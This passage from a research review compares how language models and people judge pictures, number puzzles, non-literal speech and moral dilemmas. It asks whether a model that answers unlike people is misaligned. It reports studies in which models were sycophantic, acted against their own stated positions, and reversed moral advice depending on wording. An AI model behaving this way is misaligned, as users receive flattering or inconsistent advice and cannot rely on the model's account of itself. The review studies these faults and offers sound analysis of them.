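| How much the pirates already knew, from 0 to 100 | 82 (40 people) | 80–85 in some runs, 20–30 in others | 36 | 28 |

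The mismatch on the pirate picture has the clearest explanation. The picture shows the pirates' path from the shore to where they dig, which passes close to a map that they don't pick up. GPT-5.2 gave this reason for a low rating: "They chose to detour to get the map, suggesting limited prior knowledge." The reasoning makes sense, but the pirates made no such detour. Gemini's rating was close to people's in the runs where it detected that the pirates skipped the map. Misperceiving the picture is by far the most likely cause of the mismatch for these two models.

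The cause is less certain for Claude, because Wu and colleagues print no explanation from it. Claude could have described the path correctly and still given a low rating, because people's inference also depends on how hard the map was to get. Aboody and Jara-Ettinger point out in *From information-seeking actions (and their costs)* that people who don't know something often ignore information that is too hard to get. Skipping the map therefore suggests that the pirates already knew where to dig if it was right beside the path, but not if it was on the far side of the island. Researchers could ask Claude whether the pirates took the map and how far away it was, then move the map and see whether its rating changes as people's ratings do.

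Gemini doesn't seem to have a general problem with this kind of inference. The CogGym team reran one experiment from the same paper with new participants, whose averages had an R² of 0.89 with the original participants' averages. Gemini's averages had an R² of 0.84 with the original averages.

The bicycle trial has a right answer, so the models are wrong. Gemini's explanation was that the cloth "outlines a flat rectangular surface with four protruding legs". Wu and colleagues conclude that the models treat the draped outline as the object itself, whereas people account for how cloth settles on a shape. People do seem able to do this. *The Veiled Virgin illustrates visual segmentation of shape by cause* reports that observers can tell which features of a draped surface come from the hidden object and which are folds in the cloth.

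It is harder to say whether the models fail at perception or at reasoning, partly because scientists disagree about which one people rely on. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* sets out two possibilities. The visual system may have learned features that still identify an object covered by cloth, or it may use an internal model of how physical scenes produce images. A useful first test would be to ask the models to describe the outline without naming an object. If they reported four legs that aren't in the picture, the problem would be perception, but if they described the bumps and hollows correctly and still chose the table, the problem would be reasoning about what the cloth hides.

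In the number game, participants see a few numbers from an unknown program and judge whether another number is likely to come next. All three models explained saying yes to 41 by pointing out that it is odd, like the other three numbers. Bigelow and Piantadosi (2016), in *A Large Dataset of Generalization Patterns in the Number Game*, collected 272,700 responses and found that people's answers reflect both rules, such as "even numbers", and closeness, such as "numbers near 50". Wu and colleagues suggest that people hedge between the two, while the models commit to the first simple rule that fits, which would be a difference in assumptions.

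This is the least certain of the four diagnoses. Only two of the 11 participants said yes, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%. The human answer is also puzzling, because 41 is odd and only two more than 39, so both the rule and closeness seem to be reasons to say yes. Asking about 99, which is odd but far away, and 36, which is even but close, would distinguish the effects of the rule and closeness much better. Ten identical answers also don't show that a model is certain. A model that put the chance of 41 at 60% could reasonably say yes every time, so researchers would need to ask for a probability.

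### The $51 laptop

In the laptop trial, a friend asks Fred whether his new laptop was expensive, and he says, "It cost $51." Participants rate the probability of ten prices, from $50 to $10,001. A listener who knows what laptops cost has reason to doubt that Fred means it literally. The listener's reasoning can be written as:

P(price | what Fred said) ∝ P(Fred says this | price) × P(price)

Suppose only two prices are possible, and before Fred speaks, the listener thinks $501 is 50 times as likely as $51. Fred would say "$51" 90% of the time if that was the price, and 1% of the time if the price was $501, as a joke or a slip. Multiplying each price's relative likelihood by the chance that Fred would say "$51" gives 0.9 for $51 (1 × 0.9) and 0.5 for $501 (50 × 0.01), so the probability of $51 is 64%. Even a listener who trusts Fred almost completely shouldn't be sure the price was $51, but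 Gemini put 100% on it in every run.

The mistake could lie in the models' assumptions about prices, in their assumptions about speakers, or in how they combine the two. Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025), in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*, separated these possibilities for GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They asked the models how likely various prices were for a kettle, a watch and a laptop, and how likely a buyer was to find each price expensive. The models' answers correlated with people's at 0.78 to 0.97. When the models had to interpret what a speaker meant, the correlations were only 0.37 to 0.53.

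The researchers then put each language model's own answers about prices into a mathematical model of how listeners reason, a fuller version of the formula above that includes the speaker's goals. The results correlated with human interpretations at above 0.9. The language models evidently had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it the way people do. The researchers tuned two settings in the mathematical model to the human data, which will have helped its score, but tuning probably can't explain such a large gap.

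Prompting also improved the models' interpretations. A worked example about the usual price of a toaster raised the models' correlations with people to between 0.60 and 0.77. An example that also explained the speaker's goals raised them less, to between 0.56 and 0.60, even though listeners consider both the usual price and the speaker's goals, according to the theory.

The same explanation is plausible for the newer models' answers about Fred's laptop, but nobody has repeated these tests on them. Some of the gap may also come from how people and models use the scale. People's ratings for the ten prices don't have to add up to 100%, so the researchers rescale them. A participant who rated $51 at 100%, five other prices at 80% and the rest at 0% would end up with 20% on $51, close to the human average of 19%. That participant and Gemini would both rate $51 as the most likely price and differ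 only in how certain they were.

In five runs, Claude gave every price the same rating, which becomes 10% each after rescaling. It may have misread the task or had no better way to express doubt in the format. Its answers for $51 average about 50%, although none of them was close to that.

### Checking what a vision model can see

Two of the four cases involve pictures, and researchers can check a model's perception before they test its judgment. Schulze Buschoff, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *Visual cognition in multimodal large language models*, did this with five models, including GPT-4V and Claude 3 Opus. They first asked simple questions about each picture, such as what colour the background was or how many objects there were, and then asked the question from the original experiment.

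In one experiment, the models saw photographs of towers of two to four wooden blocks. They were almost perfect on the background colour, but only GPT-4V and Claude 3 could also reliably name the blocks' colours from top to bottom. On whether the tower would stand, GPT-4V was the only model significantly better than chance. Its answers had an R² of just 0.07 with people's, compared with 0.35 between an individual person and the group. (People found the question hard too, and were right 66% of the time.)

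A perception check needs to cover the details on which the judgment depends. A tower's stability depends on how far each block overhangs the one below, and a model can name every block's colour without detecting the overhang. GPT-4V's poor judgments about the towers may therefore come from errors in perception, reasoning or both.

In another experiment, a blue figure in a maze pushes boxes around to help or hinder a red one. GPT-4V and Claude 3 always named the background colour correctly but had trouble counting the boxes, though there were never more than three. Claude 3's judgments about helping and hindering tended to be the opposite of people's, but because it couldn't reliably count the boxes, this is weak evidence about its understanding of social behaviour. Schulze Buschoff and colleagues conclude that poor basic vision partly explains the weak results in some areas. These models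 date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones have better vision, but the pirate trial shows that the problem remains.

### Are models too capable to resemble people?

ChatGPT-4 resembled people less than older models did on the bat-and-ball puzzle because it no longer made the mistake people tend to make. If low agreement usually had this cause, it would be a side effect of models becoming more accurate.

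Wu and colleagues reject this explanation for CogGym. On the 11 experiments with accuracy figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro was no more accurate than people. They also found a correlation of 0.72 between the difference in accuracy (Gemini's minus people's) and Gemini's R² on each experiment. Gemini tended to resemble people more in the experiments where it did better relative to them, which is the opposite of what the explanation predicts.

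This is good evidence about those 11 experiments, but it doesn't generalise well. The team chose experiments that people do well on, where answering correctly and answering as people do are nearly the same thing. If people answer 90% of the questions correctly, a model that answers 60% correctly must differ from them often, and a more accurate one will usually differ less. The correlation could easily be negative in experiments where most people make the same mistake. The other 247 experiments have no accuracy figures, and many have no answer key.

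Research on reading gives the opposite result. People read a word faster if the preceding words make it predictable, so psychologists use language models to estimate how predictable each word is, and check how much these estimates improve a statistical prediction of reading times. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reports that in early studies, models that were better at predicting the next word also gave estimates that predicted reading times better. This relationship reversed from about 2022, with larger models trained on much more text.

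Oh and Linzen attribute the mismatch to two kinds of superhuman memory in large models, one of which is long-term memory. After "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model gives "Tupelo" a high probability, but many readers don't know the answer and slow down at that word. An English-speaking child has encountered at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3's training text had up to 15 trillion. Two findings support this explanation. Large models underestimate how much names surprise people, and models trained on less text often predict reading times better.

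The other is short-term memory. A model can use the exact wording of a much earlier passage, so it gives repeated text a probability close to 1. People rereading the same passage speed up far less than that probability would predict. Several studies found that limiting a model's access to earlier words improved its fit to reading times, although at least one found that giving the model a human-like fading memory made the fit worse. Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary because most of it comes from ordinary texts in which nobody deliberately varied how much readers had to remember. They propose measuring how fast people read factual sentences and then asking those people whether they already knew the facts.

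A more direct test is to take away the model's advantage and see whether it behaves more like people. *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (Wang, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on ten memory tasks. With an ordinary prompt, all the models were close to perfect. They recalled lists of 20 digits, while people averaged 6.88.

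Telling the models to act like human participants made no difference on the digit task, and reminding them that people have limited memory helped only a few of them. On a task about keeping track of who lives where, both instructions made GPT-5.4 less like people. Actually limiting the models' memory worked better. Each model read the material, saved notes in a store with only four slots, roughly the number of items people can hold in mind at once, and then had to answer from the notes alone. This made the models' scores more human-like on most tasks, with the largest improvement on short-term memory.

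The superhuman explanation is therefore well supported for memory. But the models still didn't forget in the way people do:

| Digit lists | People | Models told that human memory is limited | Models with four slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting a digit wrong after getting the previous one wrong | 71% | 56% | 94% |

The models that were only told about human limits tended to repeat the whole list with one or two digits changed in the middle. The models with four slots often left off the end of the list. Limiting a model can make it err as often as people do, but in different ways.

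Wang and colleagues also tested whether the four slots help predict which of two texts people will remember better. For the best model, Llama 3 8B, the four-slot limit raised accuracy from slightly below chance to about 65%, but the other models didn't improve consistently.

These findings are compatible with CogGym's. Participants in a CogGym trial usually have all the information they need in front of them, so a perfect memory helps little, and it doesn't explain why a model would mistake a bicycle for a table.

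### Could the models remember the results?

Contamination usually makes agreement look better than it is. If the training text included people's average ratings, a model could repeat them without making any judgment. Contamination can also make agreement look worse. Books and websites that discuss a famous puzzle usually give the correct answer, so a model that recognises the puzzle may give that answer when most people would get it wrong.

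To look for contamination, Wu and colleagues gave models the materials from 175 text and image experiments, with the names removed, and asked for the title of the original paper. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the exact title for 29, Gemini 3 Flash for 18 and Claude Opus 4.7 for five. The team then scored how closely each answer matched the real title, letter by letter, and checked whether the models agreed with people more on experiments where the match was closer. The correlations were 0.11, 0.12 and 0.10, none statistically significant.

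Finding no significant correlation isn't strong evidence that contamination has no effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.26. The three results also aren't independent, because they come from the same experiments and the models tend to succeed on the same ones.

The larger problem is that recalling a title doesn't show whether a model has learned the results. A model may recall the title of a well-known article without having any record of how people rated its twelfth picture. It may also have learned the ratings from a data file that doesn't include the title. Spelling is also a poor measure of recognition, because a model that named the right authors and described the right theory would get a low score if it worded the title differently.

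Schulze Buschoff and colleagues argue that memorised results are extremely unlikely in their own tests, because the human data are usually in separate files and someone would have to match them to the pictures before a model could learn which answer goes with which picture. This argument is reasonable for older experiments, but in CogGym's files the human data are already matched to the pictures. If those files end up in training data, the argument will no longer hold for the experiments they cover.

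Better tests use results that the model can't have seen. Hewitt, Vivalt and their colleagues had models forecast the results of studies that came out after the models' training data ended, and the forecasts were still good. CogGym has no comparable test, although its team could compare a model's scores on experiments published before and after the model's training data ended.

The 15 experiments that the CogGym team reran on new people would allow another test for memorisation. A model that had memorised the original averages should match the original participants better than the new ones, because it would also reproduce the chance variation in those averages. If it had learned only how people generally judge, it should match both groups about equally well, after adjusting for sample size. Wu and colleagues report how closely Gemini agrees with the original participants, but they don't report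 its agreement with the new ones.

Researchers can also change the items. Melanie Mitchell describes an example in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*. GPT-3 had done better than people on puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does pqrs change to?" Mitchell and Martha Lewis made new versions with a rearranged alphabet or with symbols instead of letters. People solved these about as well as the originals, but the GPT models did much worse. The models' earlier success must have depended partly on familiar material, whether or not the exact puzzles were in their training data.

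### Controls from research on infants and animals

Mitchell argues that AI researchers should learn from people who study infants and animals, because they also have to work out what a participant understands without relying on its explanations. Their main method is to think of another way the participant could have produced the same behaviour, then design a control that rules it out.

Clever Hans was a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Observers suspected a trick, but Hans could also answer correctly when his trainer was away, and an official investigation in 1904 concluded that his abilities were real. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then tested him with questioners who didn't know the answer, and with questioners whose faces he couldn't see. Hans failed both tests. He had been stopping when he saw small changes in people's expressions.

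The equivalent control for a model is to remove the information it is supposed to use. Researchers could give it the question about the pirates with a blank picture, or with the map deleted. If its ratings still matched people's, they couldn't have come from the path and the map. Liu and Ding tested Centaur in a similar way, by deleting the instructions and the descriptions of the trials.

A second example shows why one control is rarely enough. In a 2007 study, infants watched a puppet try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down, and the infants usually reached for the helper. The researchers concluded that infants prefer helpful behaviour, and they had already run controls for simpler explanations, such as a preference for upward movement. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber bounced when it reached the top, which happened only in the helping scene.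 They varied the bouncing separately:

| When the climber bounced | What infants preferred |
|---|---|
| Only in the helping scene | The helper |
| Only in the hindering scene | The hinderer |
| In both scenes | Neither |

The first group replied in 2015 that the new scenes had made the climber's goal less clear. In 2024, a study across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

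Researchers could use the same approach with the bicycle, varying the hidden object and the outline separately. For example, they could drape a table so that it looks irregular and a bicycle so that it looks flat. A model that relied only on the outline would get both wrong. The results would be much stronger evidence than the reason Gemini gave, which may not reflect how it reached its answer.

Controls matter even when a model does well. Mitchell's group asked people and models to solve puzzles by finding the rule that turns one coloured grid into another, and to state that rule. The models received the colours as numbers, which people never saw. When people produced the correct grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. On one puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, Gemini's rule used the values of the colour numbers. Similarly,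 in an experiment with no answer key, a model might match people's ratings by using a feature of the prompt that people ignore.

Models can also perform worse than their reasoning ability would allow. When Mitchell's group used pictures of the grids, the models sometimes stated the right rule but couldn't apply it because they had misjudged the grid's size. Psychologists call this a difference between competence and performance. For example, young infants don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth, and Jean Piaget concluded that they don't know it still exists. Many later researchers think infants do know, but forget about the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to reach it.

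## Whether a mismatch is a failure of alignment

Suppose controls show that a model interpreted the picture and the question correctly, but it still assigns much less blame than people do. Whether that is a fault depends partly on what "alignment" means. Behavioural alignment is only a resemblance between the model's responses and people's. Binz and colleagues distinguish it from alignment in safety research, which means a model's compliance with human preferences and values.

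A model can have either kind of alignment without the other. People sometimes lie to escape blame, so a model that lied in the same situations would be more human-like and less trustworthy. A model that can repeat fifty digits is unlike people, but that isn't a defect. The two kinds are easy to confuse because both are called alignment. Wu and colleagues attribute low scores in their rerun experiments to "genuine model misalignment", meaning that the models answer differently from people. A reader who knows the word from safety research could think they mean something much more serious.

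### The argument from mismatch to misalignment

Some mismatches may still be failures of alignment in the more serious sense. The argument that a particular one is has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The score reflects how the model judges, not a fault in the prompt or the measurement.
2. A model that judges unlike people in an experiment will also do so when people use it.
3. On this subject, people's typical judgment is the right standard.
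4. So the mismatch is a failure of alignment with human judgment.

The first premise is false if, for example, the model misperceived the stimulus or misread the task. The other two premises are harder to check, because a benchmark score is not direct evidence for or against either.

### Do judgments carry over from experiments to use?

Some experiments ask a model for almost the same thing that its users do. A person who asks a chatbot whether it was wrong to miss a friend's wedding wants a moral judgment, and so does a researcher who puts a similar question to the model. A model that gives odd judgments in such experiments will probably give odd advice too.

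The link is weaker when a model acts for itself, because it could rate a shortcut as impermissible and then take it. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), a study of healthcare decisions, cites earlier research that found a gap between the moral positions models state and the decisions they make.

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) examined the related question of whether models behave as they say they will. They gave 11 models questionnaires about themselves, then four tasks that measured risk-taking in a card game, sycophancy in a version of a classic conformity experiment, honesty about confidence, and implicit bias.

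One questionnaire measured the Big Five, a set of broad personality traits, with items such as "I see myself as someone who is cautious". The other asked about the specific behaviour, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in this game. In people, intentions of this specific kind correlate with behaviour at about 0.47, while broad traits rarely get above 0.20. The specific questionnaire gave these correlations for the models:

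| | Questionnaire and task in one conversation | In separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

The Big Five predicted almost nothing in either set-up. The negative correlations mean that the firmer a model's statement that it would avoid bias, the more stereotyped its answers were. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people whose efforts to suppress a bias backfire. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive overall correlation when the conversations were separate. Giving the models personas made their self-descriptions more consistent but didn't restore the link with behaviour.

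This is only indirect evidence about judgments in experiments. A self-report describes the model itself, whereas a blame rating is about somebody else, and a thief may blame other thieves as much as everyone else does. The correlations also come from about 54 runs of each model with different settings, so they show whether small changes in a model's self-description go with small changes in its behaviour. If a model always called itself cautious and always was cautious, there would be no variation to correlate.

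The sycophancy result is the most relevant because part of it concerns behaviour alone. The models described themselves fairly similarly in the two set-ups (a correlation of 0.59), but their sycophancy in one was unrelated to their sycophancy in the other (−0.02). Having the questionnaire in the conversation evidently changed their behaviour. Ratings of blame might change just as easily if the question came from an upset user halfway through a long conversation instead of from CogGym's single-trial prompt.

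A direct test would record a model's judgments in an experiment, then give the model a realistic job, such as deciding complaints, and check whether unusual judgments predict unusual decisions. None of the large comparisons has done this.

### Where people are the right standard

On questions of physical fact, people's answers are evidence about the right answer but don't determine it. The models that identified the object under the cloth as a table were wrong because it was a bicycle, and they would have been wrong even if most people had made the same mistake. A model that matched people perfectly would also copy their errors, so it would misjudge about a third of the block towers.

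A model that mistakes a bicycle for a table has made an error of perception, which is different from failing to value what people value. The error could still be dangerous, in a household robot for example, but the remedy is better perception. CogGym's low scores on physical reasoning are therefore weak evidence about the models' values.

The premise is most convincing for language. If listeners don't take a remark literally, a model that does has misunderstood it. But the average listener can be wrong about a particular speaker. Fred, for example, may really have bought a used laptop for $51. An assistant should share people's doubt about the price, and perhaps ask him, but it doesn't need to reproduce their exact ratings.

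When a human judgment reflects a known bias, an AI's failure to match it often doesn't seem to be a failure of alignment. Most people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the two are identical. An AI medical assistant that recommended the first more often would be more like a human but worse at its job.

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, object to automatically removing cognitive biases from LLMs. Many biases are shortcuts that work well in everyday life, and a doctor may have good reason to describe a treatment positively to a frightened patient. They also point out that correcting a bias requires deciding what the unbiased answer would be. If a self-driving car is biased towards inaction, neither staying on course nor swerving is neutral. Developers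 could remove all the biases or keep the ones that work, but someone has to decide what counts as working. This is a good argument against automatic removal, but it doesn't make people's average response the standard, since a bias would stay only if it was useful.

Blame and permissibility are the hardest cases, because there is no external fact to check and no agreement that the majority is right. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked people whom a self-driving car should spare. They tended to favour people of high social status over those of low status, and fit people over unfit ones. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* compares models with people on these two preferences and seven others. A model could become more human-like by favouring high-status and fit people, but few people would want an ambulance service to use such a model. *Language Model Alignment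 in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (2024) calls the Moral Machine data a descriptive measure, and what people chose doesn't by itself show what a machine ought to choose.

People may also hold machines to a different standard. In an experiment described by HKU Law (2026), participants judged a repairman and a robot about equally when the two acted in the same moral dilemma. But when the description presented the robot's action as the product of human design, participants relied much more on moral rules to judge both the robot and its engineers. Researchers who want a human standard for a model would therefore have to choose between these judgments, and most psychology experiments record only what people think of other people.

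### When people disagree

In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to compare models with people on causal and moral judgment. They took 144 stories about causes and 62 about moral permissibility from 24 cognitive-science papers, and collected 25 yes-or-no answers to each story. In one story, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is already on it when Billy, who isn't allowed on, climbs up and the horse breaks. The horse would not have broken without both children's weight, but people tend to say that Billy caused it to break, because he broke a rule.

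Nie and colleagues labelled a story "yes" or "no" if more than 60% of people gave that answer, and "ambiguous" otherwise. GPT-4, the best of the models they tested, matched the label on 43.1% of the causal stories and 41.9% of the moral ones. They labelled 29 of the 62 moral stories ambiguous, so a program that always gave that answer would have scored 47% on them, slightly more than GPT-4. GPT-4 did better on the moral stories with a clear majority. Given one "yes" story and one "no" story, it would rank the "yes" story above the "no" story about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

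These models are old, but two points from the study still apply. Nie and colleagues call their score "agreement" instead of "accuracy" because they don't want to imply that more agreement is always better. They also found that models weighed the factors in the stories, such as whether someone broke a rule, differently from people. Sauter and Schirmer (*Between Rules and Reality*, 2026) report something similar for 22 more recent models. They changed the consequences, emotions or relationships in moral dilemmas, and found that the changes that affected models most were different from those that affected people most. A model could therefore agree with people on one set of stories but disagree with them on the next, because it weighs the factors differently.

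Disagreement among people remains a problem for newer comparisons. Russo, Nozza and colleagues (2026) collected 1,618 real dilemmas from an online advice forum, along with many people's judgments of each. Models matched the human judgments only where people largely agreed, and did much worse as disagreement grew. *Who Gets the Kidney?*, a 2025 study of how models allocate scarce organs, describes the same pattern and examines indecision.

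Some of this decline is built into the comparison. If 95% of people find an action acceptable, a model that always outputs "acceptable" is wrong about the split by 5 percentage points. If 55% do, the same model is wrong by 45 points, even though it gives the majority answer both times. When people divide almost evenly, there is no typical judgment for a model to match, and the most it can do is identify the division and report it to the user.

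### Following a principle or resembling people

In court, the law provides a standard other than public opinion. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025), in *Human Realignment*, used moral dilemmas to study what this means for models that advise judges. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and o3-mini each answer 41 dilemmas at least 25 times. One was the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from five people towards one.

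On average, 52% of people chose to intervene, which usually meant sacrificing a few people to save more. Overall, the models chose to intervene in 64% of their answers. The rate was 79% for GPT-4, 76% for o3-mini and about 54% for GPT-3.5, which gave most of the answers and often refused to choose.

The gap is less certain than it looks. Some of the human figures come from neal.fun, a website where anyone can play trolley problems, so the players don't represent any particular population. The significance test also treats the 41 human averages as 20,498 separate observations, which makes its p-value far too small. There is stronger evidence that models and people often disagreed widely on individual dilemmas.

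At least one of those disagreements may come from the prompt. In one dilemma, a surgeon can save five patients by killing a healthy one for her organs, and GPT-4 chose to do so almost every time. But Engel and colleagues added a final line to some of the dilemmas to give them all the same two options. Their example, "If you pull the lever, you will save five patients," leaves out the woman who dies, and GPT-4 may have been responding to that line.

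Engel and colleagues don't claim that a court should follow the majority. In 2006, for example, Germany's constitutional court struck down a law that let the government shoot down a hijacked plane to save people on the ground, because the state may not weigh lives against each other. A model that advises German judges should respect this rule even if most people would shoot. The researchers therefore gave the models written principles and measured how often they still intervened:

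| Principle in the prompt | GPT-4 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 76% |
| Never weigh lives against each other | 70% | 13% |
| Balance human dignity against the number of lives | 89% | 73% |
| Save as many lives as possible | 87% | 82% |

GPT-4 largely ignored the strict rule, while o3-mini mostly obeyed it. Obeying the rule moved o3-mini's choices further from people's than they had been with no principle. A court bound by the rule would still want o3-mini, even though its obedience would lower its score for behavioural alignment.

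The 2026 journal version adds four models from other companies. According to its abstract, quoted in Roth's *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people, but Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to the principles.

### Three biases in moral advice

*Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2024) reports almost the opposite tendency. The researchers gave 22 realistic problems to a representative sample of 285 Americans and to GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine set a person's own interest against the group's (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger preference for inaction than people did.

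The conflict with Engel and colleagues' result probably comes from the different dilemmas used. A trolley problem reduces the choice to a number of lives, whereas a realistic dilemma has uncertain consequences and more than one reason not to act. Neither study can support a general claim that models are more willing than people to sacrifice someone for the greater good.

In a second study, with 474 people, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas and found that most of the models tended to answer "no". 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For 'Good' Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which a roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. A model with this bias answers "no" whether it is asked if you should leave the call to help or if you should stay on the call. People didn't show this bias. A third study, with 491 people and everyday dilemmas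 from Reddit, gave the same results.

The models also differed from people by being more altruistic when self-interest conflicted with the group's. So the research found three mismatches, and they call for different verdicts:

- The bias towards "no" is a fault whatever people do, because the model gives opposite advice about the same choice.
- The preference for inaction is one that people share to a lesser degree. A model that matched people exactly would still have it, so agreement with people can't show how much of it is justified.
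- The extra altruism makes the models less like people but not obviously worse. It could become a fault if a model pressed users to give up more than they could afford.

Cheung and colleagues traced the first two to post-training for chatbot use, because neither the base version of Llama nor Centaur showed them. Developers who rely on users' ratings could easily miss the bias towards "no", because a user who sees only one wording of the question gets a reasonable-sounding answer and can't tell that the other wording would have reversed it.

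### Is it enough to predict people's judgments?

Perhaps an AI doesn't need to judge as people do, as long as it can predict their judgments and act on them. A nurse can respect a patient's religious objections to a treatment without sharing them. On this view, a model's verbalized distributions of human answers matter more than its own answers. An advantage of this view is that a model can predict that people will disagree without taking a side, and recognise a human bias without adopting it.

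To judge whether a mismatch is a failure of alignment, researchers need to keep several questions apart. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues ask models what would be morally right, what people would actually do, and what the model itself would decide. Their dilemmas are about whether to report someone's crime, and they vary how serious the crime is and how close the relationship is.

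A mismatch can arise because a model predicts people's judgments badly or because it fails to act on its predictions. Engel and colleagues found both problems in the GPT models. When asked to predict people's choices, the models underestimated how often people would refuse to trade lives. The models then traded lives more often than they had predicted people would.

Another difficulty is predicting judgments about new situations. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, argue that this is easier for a system that represents the world as people do, which roughly means that it treats the same things as similar. Suppose a system learns that people disapprove of keeping a lost wallet. If it groups actions by the objects involved, it may predict that people also disapprove of returning a lost wallet. If it groups actions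 as people do, it is more likely to predict that they disapprove of keeping a lost phone.

They tested the idea with simple learning agents that repeatedly chose among actions described in text. The reward for each choice depended on how people had rated that action, and the agents used similarity judgments to generalise from actions they had tried to ones they hadn't. Agents whose similarity judgments were closer to people's made fewer bad choices while learning and generalised better. This held for morality and for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness.

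The experiment is much simpler than an assistant's work. Its agents were learning to predict people's ratings, so the result shows what helps a system predict well and doesn't refute the view that prediction is enough. It does give developers a reason to care about some mismatches even if they only want prediction. But those mismatches are in what a system treats as similar, which CogGym's R² doesn't measure. Two models could give the same ratings of twenty actions and still generalise differently to the next one.

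### Can a machine copy human behaviour at all?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* that using machine learning to build a system with human-like cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the time required grows so fast with the complexity of the situations the system must handle that nobody could finish.

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer who can use any learning method and sample as much human behaviour as she likes. She must find a program of limited size that behaves as a person might in new situations at least somewhat more often than chance. They prove that any method that could always do this efficiently could also efficiently solve problems that computer scientists believe have no efficient solution. They conclude that such a method almost certainly doesn't exist, and that current AI systems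 are at best "decoys" that distort our picture of human thought.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, Guerzhoy (2024) replies that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the data. The proof shows that no method can work efficiently for every possible pattern of situations and responses, but people's behaviour is one particular pattern and may have a structure that makes it easier to learn. Similarly, finding the shortest route through many cities is hard in general but trivial if they all lie along one road. To repair the proof, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and take account of the kinds of pattern that a given learning system learns easily.

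Current results don't settle the dispute. The best models do far better than guessing on CogGym, but CogGym is a fixed set of short experiments, and the theorem is about how the difficulty grows over all situations.

Even if the theorem applies to people, it has little effect on the argument that a mismatch shows misalignment. No learned system could then be guaranteed to match human behaviour in general, so it would be unreasonable to require a complete match before calling a system aligned. But the argument requires only agreement on a particular subject where people's judgment is the right standard, such as what a speaker meant.
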